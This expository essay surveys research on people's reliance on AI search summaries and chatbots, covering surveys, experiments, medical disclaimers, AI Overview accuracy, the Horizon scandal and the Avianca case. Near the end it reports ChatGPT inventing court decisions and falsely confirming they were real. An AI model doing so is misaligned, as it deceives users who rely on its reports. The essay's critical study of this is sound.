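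Default placement is easier to assess. People choose to open a chatbot, but AI summaries appear in search results whether they want them or not. In an August 2026 survey of US adults by the polling organisation Pew Research Center, 77% said they came across these summaries at least sometimes, and 59% said often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, notes that the summaries may have become more common, or people may have become better at noticing them. Browsing records suggest that most people were already encountering them in March 2025, when around six in ten of the 900 adults whose records Pew bought visited a search page with an AI summary.

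Putting AI answers in search results matters most for people who would not have looked for them. About three quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use chatbots, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Yet a third of that age group often see AI summaries, according to Pew's August figures, reported in the newsletter Plainspoke (2026). Most people who don't use chatbots have no plans to start. If they still read AI answers, it is because a search engine showed them the answers.

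People who see a summary don't necessarily rely on it. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 60% of adults said they read the summaries, 30% said they didn't and 10% weren't sure. Among 18- to 29-year-olds, 72% said they read them, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*. In the August survey, 58% of those who had seen summaries trusted them at least somewhat, but only 25% called them extremely or very useful. These ratings are moderate, but people can still read and act on an answer they consider only somewhat useful.

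Placement also can't explain why people use ChatGPT, since they have to seek it out. TechnologyChecker's *ChatGPT Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

### How many people look things up with chatbots

Searching for information is the most common use of chatbots that Pew Research Center asked about. In its February survey, 42% of US adults said they used chatbots for this (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). News reports have sometimes misread this figure as a share of chatbot users, as *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) does. Since 49% of adults use chatbots, about six in seven users search for information with them. The same survey found that 20% of adults use chatbots for medical advice. The share of adults who use chatbots was 33% in 2024, but Pew has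 since changed the wording of the question, so the true rise may be somewhat larger or smaller.

For news, chatbots are still far behind search engines. In August 2026, 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that only 8% were asking them about the 2026 elections. Seven in ten get news from search engines at least sometimes, and Reed (2026) found in *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* that they often do so to learn more about a story or to check whether it is true. The placement of AI summaries therefore matters more than the chatbot figures alone suggest, because a person who uses a search engine to check what a chatbot wrote may find another generated answer at the top of the page.

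*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of people who get news from chatbots at least sometimes come across information they think is inaccurate. But according to Plainspoke, only 29% find it easy to tell what is true, while 36% find it difficult and 34% aren't sure. Pew did not check the news itself, so some of what people took for errors may have been accurate, and they presumably missed some real errors.

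Surveys depend on people remembering and describing what they do. Chatterji and colleagues instead used an automated system to classify about 1.1 million messages to ChatGPT, without anyone reading them. Their "Seeking Information" category covers facts that should be the same for every user, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. It grew from 14% of messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later, while writing tasks fell from 36% to 24%. Total messages grew more than fivefold over the same year, so the number seeking information must have grown at least eightfold.

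The 24% figure probably understates how often people ask ChatGPT things they might have searched for, because it excludes questions about health and general how-to advice. Those belong to "Practical Guidance", a category that made up about 29% of messages. In another classification by the same researchers, 49% of messages were "asking" for information or advice.

Chatterji and colleagues write that seeking information on ChatGPT "appears to be a very close substitute for web search". Their data support this comparison for the kinds of questions people ask, but don't show that people search the web less, because the researchers did not track the same people's web searches. They cite better models and people gradually discovering new uses as reasons why use keeps growing. Marketing and the search function that ChatGPT gained during the same period may also have contributed, but the study wasn't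 designed to separate these causes.

### What a single answer leaves out

Shah and Bender objected to all this before ChatGPT existed, in a paper responding to the 2021 Google proposals. Their central claim is that finding relevant information quickly is only one reason people search. People also search to learn what options exist, to compare sources and to work out what they need to know. A system that goes straight from question to answer removes the steps in which they do this.

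One of their examples is a tenant who asks a search engine, "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The relevant pages come from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and companies that prey on people in trouble. A list of results shows the tenant that all of these exist. A chatbot might blend several pages into one paragraph and link to one or two of them, so the tenant would not know what range of help was available or which sources had supplied the advice.

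In another example, someone in the United States wants the number of a 24-hour advice nurse, not realising that the right number depends on their hospital or insurer. Many web pages say that "you" can call at any time, without specifying who "you" are. The names of different hospitals and insurers in a list of search results might alert the person that the number varies, but a chatbot that supplies only a telephone number gives no such hint. A human librarian would ask about the person's insurance before giving a number.

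Shah and Bender draw three objections from such cases. An answer looks more final than a set of pointers, so people may stop searching. An answer that merges several sources hides how much they differ. A false answer can lead the search into a dead end that is hard to escape.

Shah and Bender illustrate the first objection with an example from Google's search engine. In 2021, it responded to the question "What is the ugliest language in India?" with "Kannada", a language that around 40 million people speak. The answer presupposed that a language can be the ugliest. Search engines were therefore already giving single answers, with some of the same problems, before they used generative AI. Shah and Bender also concede that ordinary search results can be unreliable, since people who spread misinformation can get their pages listed next to credible ones.

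Part of the paper is now out of date. Shah and Bender argued that language models could not reason about things like arithmetic or time, and that a chatbot able to replace the librarian would take "science-fiction level advances". Current chatbots can do arithmetic, search the web and ask a user about their insurance. But the objections to the single answer don't depend on those limits. Even a chatbot that makes no factual errors has to leave out some sources, and nothing in the answer alerts the user when it omits a good one.

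### The companies' reply

Google and Microsoft answer that their products still give people links, save them steps and handle questions that were too hard for search. Reid gives the example of someone looking for a yoga studio in Boston that is popular with locals, within walking distance and cheap for new members. With AI Overviews, this would take one question instead of several searches and a comparison of maps and price lists.

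This reply is stronger when people already know what they want. The yoga customer has stated the criteria in the question, so little is lost if software applies them. Shah and Bender's counterexample is someone who is buying a mattress without knowing what one should cost or which features matter, and who learns this by browsing. In its announcement, Microsoft recommends its chatbot for a similar purchase, a television, and says it lets people refine their search until they get "the complete answer". But a shopper who has no criteria can refine the search only with whatever the chatbot brings up. Shah and Bender accept that direct answers seem to work well for simple look-ups, except on sensitive questions, such as how much alcohol someone taking the opioid painkiller OxyContin can safely drink.

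The links partly answer the complaint about hidden sources. Shah and Bender had warned that the generated text was not guaranteed to match the page it cited, and the *HalluHard* results described earlier suggest that the problem persists on difficult questions. Links also help only readers who open them. Reid wrote that links in AI Overviews get more clicks than the same pages would get as ordinary results, though she gave no figures. In *Google users are less likely to click on links*, Lieb (2025) found that people clicked on links to other websites less often when a summary appeared. Both can be true, since pages linked in the summary may gain fewer readers than the pages below it lose.

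The companies have the stronger case on whether people want chatbots for search. Shah and Bender called a machine that answers questions "a technologist's dream" and saw no evidence that anybody had asked for one, but more than a billion people now choose to use ChatGPT every week, many of them to look things up. People who want a search with fewer steps may still learn less from it. Shah and Bender's case rests on theory and worked examples, so experiments are needed to find out whether people do learn less.

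### The missing disclaimers

The companies seldom mention errors in their announcements. Pichai called Bard experimental, and Microsoft wrote in 2023 that its teams were working to address misinformation, but neither Microsoft nor Reid warned readers in their launch announcements that a generated answer may be false. Users are more likely to see such a warning in the product, as a notice that stays on the screen or as part of an answer.

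Warnings in chatbot answers have become rare, at least for medical questions. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 language models 500 questions of the kind patients type into search engines, asking each question three times. They counted a disclaimer only when the response explicitly said that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice.

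| Year of the model's release | Models tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The decline was probably less smooth than the table suggests. The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The average for 2024 depends almost entirely on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. If the average counts all nine models equally, as those for 2023 and 2025 do, the other eight averaged only about 1%, which means most developers' models had nearly stopped giving disclaimers by 2024.

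Sharma and colleagues collected all the answers between February and April 2025, so they compared older models with newer ones, not what users saw in 2022 with what users saw in 2025. They also used the interface meant for programmers, so they would not have seen any notice that a chatbot's website displays around the answer. They did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer.

Disclaimers were never common on the questions where people might most want them, such as whether two drugs are safe to take together. GPT-3.5 Turbo included them in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of its answers about the safety and interactions of medicines.

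The researchers also asked models to interpret 1,500 medical images, and reported that the share of responses with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% for models released in 2023 to 1.05% for those released in 2025. The second number doesn't match their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type, and averaging it with the other three models from 2025 gives about 10%, which is still a fall but a smaller one. Models were more likely to add a disclaimer when the image showed something serious. With GPT-4 Turbo, the rate reached 52% for the mammograms most suggestive of cancer.

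Models that interpreted the images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Sharma and colleagues consider this a safety concern, because even an accurate model can't replace a doctor. Warnings are still useful when a model is more accurate, because the harm from a wrong answer about cancer is so large that checking would usually be worth the trouble. The correlation doesn't show that developers removed disclaimers because accuracy had improved, since newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

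### Does marketing make people defer more?

There is little causal evidence that promises of trustworthy answers, together with fewer warnings, have made people more deferential. *Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* (2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, tested this directly in an experiment with more than 900 people on legal advice from chatbots.

The experiment randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group read a marketing claim modelled on OpenAI's statements about GPT-4's performance on the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. Three groups read a weak, medium and strong warning respectively, and the fifth read neither a claim nor a warning. Everyone then considered a legal problem, stated what they would do about it, consulted a chatbot and gave their opinion of its advice. The marketing claim had no significant effect on trust. Some participants' comments suggested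 that it had influenced them, but comments are poor evidence of cause because people often don't know what changed their minds.

A result like this is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 180 people, which is enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations about four times out of five, but usually too few to detect one of 0.15. The "expert" label on financial advice had an effect of nearly half a standard deviation. An effect that large would almost certainly have shown up here too, so a claim about an exam is probably less persuasive than a label on the advice itself.

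The experiment might also understate the influence of marketing for other reasons. Participants read one claim once, whereas the public has been hearing about chatbots since 2022. The comparison group had lived through the same publicity and may already have believed the claim. Participants also used the chatbot before they rated it, and a page of fluent legal advice could easily affect their ratings more than a sentence about an exam. In the same survey, 21% of people had already asked a chatbot for legal advice, and the vast majority of them found it credible and acted on it. Finally, the experiment tested a claim about ability. A promise to do the searching for people might work differently, by persuading them that the checking has already been done.

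The warnings, which imitated those on leading chatbots, did not significantly reduce people's trust in the chatbot or their reliance on it either. The strong version seemed to have a modest effect, but the evidence was inconclusive. The disappearance of medical disclaimers may therefore have changed people's behaviour less than one would fear. A warning that is the same for every answer does not help people tell which answers are wrong. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, wording that varied from answer to answer strongly affected how much people believed each one.

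*Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* concludes that developers who overstate what their chatbots can do may be liable under consumer protection law or for negligent misrepresentation. The experiment gives only limited support to such a case. Negligent misrepresentation generally requires that somebody relied on the false statement, and a company could point out that people who read the bar exam claim trusted the chatbot about as much as people who didn't.

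## What changes when one answer replaces a list of links?

People deferred to search engines long before chatbots existed. In 2007 Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues published *In Google we trust*, an experiment that tracked college students' eyes as they chose links from Google's results. The researchers had secretly reordered the results, so that less relevant pages could appear near the top. Students still strongly preferred the higher links, even when the extracts lower down were more relevant. They looked more closely at the reordered results, so they may have sensed that something was wrong, but they did less well than with results in the normal order. A later eye-tracking study, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, reports that the 2007 students trusted Google's ranking "more than their own rational judgements", and found that this trust had since weakened but not disappeared.

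A ranking is a recommendation, and clicking the top link without comparing the extracts is automation bias in the original sense, though it is usually a sensible shortcut. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, found that people took longer and failed more often when the page they needed was low on the first page of results. Someone who never looks that far down also can't find out that the search engine put a better page there.

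Still, the students in 2007 had the contrary evidence on the same screen and made some use of it. A chatbot's answer leaves out the alternatives, so users have to look for them. Experiments that compare chatbots with conventional search can show how much the list of links protected people from deferring too readily.

### Chatbots compared with web search

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to imagine running a delivery service and choose between two SUVs in each of five rounds. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length. The researchers randomly gave each person either a search engine built on Bing or a tool built on GPT-3.5, which replied in text without links. The tool was generally reliable in the first four rounds. In the fifth, it tended to understate the cargo space of the Toyota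 4Runner because it mixed up the figures for the rear seats up and folded down.

People using the AI tool averaged 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for people using the search engine. In the first four rounds, the two groups were about equally accurate (95% and 92%). In the fifth, 93% of the search engine users chose correctly, but only 47% of the AI tool users did.

Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 27 ended up with a wrong answer in the last round, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle without asking again. The other 24 received right answers and chose correctly. They had avoided the tool's error rather than caught it, often by rephrasing the question or by asking several questions instead of pasting in the whole problem. The AI group and the comparison group rated their results as about equally reliable, and people liked the AI tool much more (4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1).

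Whether the time saved is worth the errors depends on how common such errors are. Suppose that one decision in 20 resembled the fifth round, and that the two tools were equally accurate on the rest. Over 100 decisions, the AI tool would save about three hours and cause two or three extra mistakes, or roughly one for every 80 minutes saved. That would be acceptable for choosing a restaurant but not for choosing a van. GPT-3.5 is a very old model that made more mistakes than current ones, so the experiment is better evidence of how people react to a wrong answer than of how often they get one.

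In a larger experiment, people chose faster and more accurately with a chatbot. Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *A New Era of Online Search?*, had about 1,500 Americans use either ChatGPT or Google to pick the best of three smartphones or theme parks according to set criteria. Participants could also visit other websites, and software recorded whether they did. The difference in accuracy was largest for theme parks, where the relevant facts were harder to find. There, 59% of ChatGPT users chose the right park, compared with 39% of Google users, according to the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making*. Google users did only slightly better than guessing, which would have produced about 33%.

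Only 12% of the ChatGPT users visited an outside website, compared with 73% of the Google users. The institute where most of the researchers work concludes that ChatGPT users trusted the recommendations without verifying them. Trusting them was a good policy on average. But the overall accuracy figures combine cases when ChatGPT was right with cases when it was wrong, so we can't tell from them how many of the 41% who chose the wrong park were following bad advice. Participants in general still preferred Google for future searches, partly out of habit.

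Other comparisons have also found no loss of accuracy. Yazan and colleagues summarise an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which people used both Bing Chat and ordinary Bing search across 24 tasks. They felt more successful with the chatbot and put in less effort, but did about equally well with both. Si and colleagues found that people checked claims faster with a chatbot than by reading Wikipedia passages, and with similar accuracy overall, but wrong explanations from the chatbot lowered accuracy. Average accuracy can therefore stay the same while people make more errors on the questions the chatbot gets wrong and fewer on the others.

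### Searching for health information

In the experiments so far, the researchers decided which tool people used. Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, put web search and a GPT-3.5 chatbot side by side and let 22 people choose. Each participant answered four yes-or-no health questions before and after searching, while thinking aloud. The study shows how people moved between the tools, but it can't show which one is better because it didn't assign them at random.

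The participants used only web search for 26 of the 88 answers and got 77% right. They used only the chatbot for 17 and got 76% right. They used both for the other 45 and got 47% right. People mostly used both on the two hardest questions, which account for 33 of the 34 wrong answers, so the lower score doesn't show that using both tools is harmful. Those questions were whether antioxidants help with female subfertility and whether traction helps with lower back pain. According to the medical reviews the researchers relied on, neither does.

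The published counts allow a fairer comparison. On the two hard questions, people who used only web search must have been right in 5 or 6 of 11 cases, people who used both tools in 5 or 6 of 29, and people who used only the chatbot in at most 1 of 4. Web search alone looks better on these questions, but the numbers are tiny, and people who were already confused may have been more likely to try a second tool.

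Searching made people more confident whether or not it improved their answers. On the traction question, the share of correct answers fell from 59% before searching to 14% afterwards, while average confidence rose from 2.1 to 5.5 out of 7. Earlier research had found the same pattern with ordinary search engines, so it did not start with chatbots.

A chatbot's answers may make it harder to notice a failed search. Eight participants switched from web search to the chatbot, 12 times in all, because the results hadn't given them what they wanted. Participants tended not to leave the chatbot for that reason, because it always produced something that addressed the question. Some did return to web search to check the chatbot's answer. But in the 17 cases where people used only the chatbot, they tried to verify an answer just once. That participant asked the chatbot which studies supported its claim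 and ended up with the right answer.

Across all 88 answers, people were no more likely to be right if they compared sources, looked at where a claim came from or tested it against what they knew (a correlation of 0.03). The most common and easiest check was to judge a page by its source, but chatbot users couldn't do this because the chatbot gave no sources. One participant noted the lack of sources, then said they would trust the chatbot's answer "100%".

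### Who checks when checking is easy?

Many people now have both a chatbot and a search engine open. Yazan and colleagues tested whether this protects them from the chatbot's mistakes. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.1 and could search the web, was wrong on half the questions. Participants could ask it follow-up questions, press a button that opened Google's results without an AI summary, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

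The chatbot's errors still misled some users who could check its answers. After statistical adjustment, users' odds of answering correctly were almost eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong.

Most people checked ordinary websites either for every question or for none. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited them on all six questions and 63 on none. The question made practically no difference to whether they checked, and they visited websites about as often when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Yet when asked how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 people described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Only 54 visited websites on some questions and not on others. Some of the rest may have been selective in their use of other AI sources, but many probably thought their habits were better than they were.

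People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open a website. They were more willing to ask the chatbot itself about its answers, although this isn't an independent check. The researchers measured trust after the task, however, so checking may also have affected trust. For example, someone who checked six answers and found three errors would have had good reason to report low trust.

Trust helped people when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out over the whole experiment. If the chatbot had been wrong less than half the time, trusting it would probably have helped overall. People who knew more about the technology (terms such as "token" and "hallucination") tended to be more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, although they were no more or less likely to check its answers. Perhaps they were better at judging what they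 found.

### What warmth did

The researchers randomly assigned each person a neutral or a warm chatbot. Both presented the same information, but the warm one opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Warmth had no clear effect on how often people checked. But the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot, though the plausible range runs from barely higher to about four times as high.

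Yazan and colleagues stress that warmth made people more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. They argue that people who found conflicting sources felt unsure, and that the friendly manner tipped them towards the chatbot. However, the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly as large, though it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A simpler explanation is that warmth made people somewhat more agreeable in general. Warmth had no clear effect on accuracy. Each question had four options, so some people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer would have picked another wrong one.

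### Why a second AI source predicted accuracy

People who visited more AI sources, such as another chatbot or an AI summary, got more questions right, but those who visited more ordinary websites did not. Yazan and colleagues suggest that consulting another AI could be a good way to verify an answer, since it can combine many pages quickly.

Their further analysis gives reason to doubt that using more AI sources made people more accurate. People who generally used more of them were more accurate, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they used more than usual. If the second source had supplied the right answers, accuracy should have risen on those questions. People who consult several AI systems may simply be better at this kind of task. The link between using more sources and accuracy was also clear only when the first chatbot was right. Using a second AI seems to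 have been associated mainly with accepting good answers, and there was no clear sign that it helped people catch bad ones.

Ordinary web search failed because the chatbot's wrong answers were easy to confirm and participants, according to the researchers, tended to treat one agreeing source as enough. The researchers chose questions on which web pages conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and several sources wrongly call it the first. A participant who had just read "Asian elephants" could easily find a page that agreed.

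Web search would presumably do better on questions where most pages are right, but it can mislead people in other settings too. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues, in which searching online to evaluate false or misleading news articles made people 18–22% more likely to rate them as true. An earlier experiment by Kim's group gives some idea of the effect of adding a chatbot. People answering medical questions with an AI could consult other sources, but they consulted them less than people without the AI and did worse.

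The participants in the warmth experiment were an unusual group, because most people who began the survey quit when they learned they would have to install the browser extension. Those who stayed knew that the researchers could see the pages they visited, which may have encouraged them to check. Even so, they reached only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited through the chatbot's own links.

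### What happens to clicks

Pew Research Center's browsing records show something similar for Google's AI Overviews. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed 68,879 searches that 900 US adults made in March 2025. About 18% of these searches produced an AI Overview.

| What people did next | With an AI Overview | Without one |
|---|---|---|
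| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Searches that trigger AI Overviews tend to be longer than other searches and more often start with a question word, and people may need fewer clicks to answer them. The differences in people's behavior remained after the researchers adjusted for such features and for each person's habits, but the study was not an experiment, so something else about the searches could still explain part of the gap. The researchers collected the results pages on April 10 and 11, up to six weeks after people had seen the originals. Some pages had probably gained or lost an Overview in the meantime, which would tend to make the measured difference smaller than the real one.

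Fewer clicks don't necessarily mean more overreliance. A person who wants to know when a shop closes has no reason to open another page once the answer appears. Search engineers call this "good abandonment". *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's attempt to detect it using other signs of whether a search succeeded. On searches without a click, the measure achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.68, where guessing scores 0.5. Microsoft did only moderately better than guessing even with this extra information, so outsiders can't conclude much about users' success from clicks alone.

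People also often left results pages without clicking before AI summaries. On pages without an Overview in Pew's data, people clicked a result only 15% of the time, and they often searched again or went to another site. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of Google searches that end without a click to an outside website at around 60%. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) showed that clicks on ranked links are also a biased measure of what people find relevant.

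The most informative number in the Pew study is therefore the 1% rate at which people opened a summary's sources. People may have good reasons not to open a search result, but they can't check a summary against its sources without opening one. The true rate of checking may be a little higher, because the researchers recorded at most three sources per Overview and a few people will have checked in other ways. Even so, such a low rate makes it unlikely that links keep AI summaries accurate by letting readers inspect the evidence.

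AI answers had more favourable effects on reading in a randomized experiment at The Washington Post. In October and November 2024, some people who searched the newspaper's website saw an AI answer above the usual results, with links to up to five articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) compares 10,922 readers assigned to the AI answers with 26,639 who got only the usual results. It reports that AI search diversified readers' collective attention and increased the information they had in common. A single answer can evidently direct readers to a wider range of articles. But every article came from the same newspaper, so readers had little need to judge which sources to trust. They were also looking for news to read rather than trying to settle a question of fact.

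### How accurate are AI summaries?

If hardly anyone opens the sources, the summaries need to be accurate. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to test Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions mentioned earlier. Oumi ran the test in October 2025, when the hardest questions went to Google's Gemini 2 model, and again in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. According to the newspaper's article, reprinted in the Miami Herald (*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*), accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of correct answers that were not fully supported by their linked pages also rose, from 37% to 56%.

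Because the second pair of figures covers only the correct answers, it helps to convert everything to shares of all answers:

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the linked pages fully supported it | 54% | 40% |
| Right, but the linked pages did not fully support it | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

The upgrade gave people who accept whatever the summary contains two fifths fewer wrong answers. It helped people who check less clearly, because they could confirm only 40% of answers from the links, down from 54%. Failing to confirm an answer also became weaker evidence that the answer was wrong. If the linked pages never fully support a wrong answer, about two thirds of the unsupported answers were right in October, and 85% were right by February. Readers who can't find a claim in the links will usually have wasted their effort, and may learn not to check.

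Google objected that SimpleQA, which OpenAI built, contains errors and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". Errors in the answer key could make the Overviews look less accurate than they were, but they are less likely to explain the improvement, because Oumi used the same test both times. The second objection is stronger, because the 9% error rate on the test may not hold for everyday searches. Neither objection does much to explain why the links supported fewer of the correct answers.

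The method has other limits. Oumi checked the answers with its own AI system, which can also make mistakes. Google may also generate a different answer to the same question seconds later. In Google's own test, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time when working alone, but the company said AI Overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results first.

More caution is needed with the article's claim that Google provides tens of millions of wrong answers every hour, which is based on more than 5 trillion searches a year. At a 9% error rate, Google would have to show an AI Overview on about 40% of searches to give even 20 million wrong answers an hour. Pew found AI Overviews on 18% of searches in March 2025, which would mean about 9 million wrong answers an hour. AI Overviews have probably become more common since then, but everyday questions may be easier than those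 in the test.

The risk may be greater on some subjects than it is overall. Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit by Hu and colleagues, who found AI Overviews on 84% of results pages for searches about baby care and pregnancy. The Overviews gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings.

Some errors in the Oumi test show why links are an unreliable safeguard even for a careful reader. Google's summary gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. A reader who opened all three of the summary's links could still have been unsure, because one was a Facebook post without the date, one was a travel blog that was vague about it, and one was a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google answered that there was no record of his induction, but it linked to a page that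 listed him, so a single click would have exposed the mistake.

Links shown with an AI summary sometimes help readers notice its errors. In late 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. According to the AI Overview, there were no credible reports of his death. Directly below it was a link to a Daily Mail article headlined "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death". Punwasi noticed the contradiction without opening anything, which would have been impossible if the page had shown only the summary.

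## What harm has deference done outside the laboratory?

Google's mistake about Hulk Hogan was easy to spot and did little harm. Errors do more damage when an organisation acts on them and the people harmed can't access the evidence. The best-documented British example began two decades before ChatGPT.

### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office held them liable for missing money. Faults in Horizon made it report shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office told subpostmasters to make up the difference and prosecuted many of them. According to Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon's figures.

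Some of the subpostmasters prosecuted using data from the Post Office's Horizon accounting system went to prison. *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), a summary of the public inquiry's first findings, calls the ordeal "disastrous". The full volume adds that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

A change in the law had made these prosecutions easier. Under a 1984 act, anyone who relied on a computer's output in court had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended dropping this requirement, and the *Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999* repealed it. According to the act's official notes, courts would then presume that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. If a defendant produced such evidence, the prosecution would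 have to prove that the system was sound. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage* reports that the Post Office had supported the change, calling the old rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint".

The presumption resembles automation bias in the original sense, because a court can accept the computer's output without looking for other evidence. The rule is reasonable for most purposes, since most computers work and proving it in every trial would be slow. But it puts the burden of raising doubts on the defendant. Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults, while a subpostmaster saw little more than a total on a screen. Subpostmasters could hardly check a figure, even though they had an enormous amount to lose if it was wrong. The Post Office could have checked much more easily, but a wrong answer did it little harm at the time.

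Raising doubts about Horizon didn't always prevent a conviction either. At Seema Misra's trial in 2010, her lawyers argued that Horizon might be at fault, and both sides called computer experts. The jury still convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

How much of this was deference is debatable. According to BCS, the professional body for computing, the Ministry of Justice blamed "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence". *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports the inquiry's finding that senior people at the Post Office should have known Horizon was faulty. Someone who hides a system's faults is not deferring to it. Deference better describes what juries did, and perhaps what was done by investigators who had never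 heard about the faults.

The investigators did have one clue, which was a sharp rise in convictions. Computer Weekly gives an average of six convictions of subpostmasters or staff a year before Horizon, while Law Gazette's figure works out at more than 50 a year afterwards. The two counts may not cover exactly the same prosecutions, but the rise is too large for that to matter much. The rise could have meant that the software was exposing thefts that paper accounts had hidden, or that the software was wrong. In December 2019, after subpostmasters sued the Post Office, the High Court found that computer errors could have caused the shortfalls. Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions in 2024.

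The presumption has outlasted the scandal. In the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the government asked for views on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose and suggested that any reform should cover software-generated evidence, such as Horizon's accounts, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. In March 2026 members of the House of Lords proposed abolishing the presumption. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that they withdrew the proposal after a minister offered to deal with the problem through court rules. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, said this left the "absurdity" in place. He also cited the minister's summary of stricter practice abroad, including in Germany, where systems must pass formal tests before courts rely on their output.

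The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the criminal court rules, discussed a draft that May. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer was working. The committee approved the draft for consultation with the peers who had taken part in the debate. But *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, contain nothing on computer evidence. The inquiry's remaining five volumes are also late. In July 2026 its chair wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026) that they were still "some months away". Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reports that the police are waiting for the volumes before recommending any charges.

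### Invented court cases

Lawyers have less excuse than the subpostmasters, because they can look up a court decision. In early 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, was representing Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart. Avianca argued that Mata had sued too late. Schwartz asked ChatGPT for decisions that supported his client, and it produced six that did not exist, with plausible names and quotations.

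Schwartz later testified that he had thought ChatGPT was a "super search engine". His firm's legal database gave him little access to federal cases. When he couldn't find one of the cases, he assumed it was unpublished or hard to obtain. He also asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca didn't look up the cases because he trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years.

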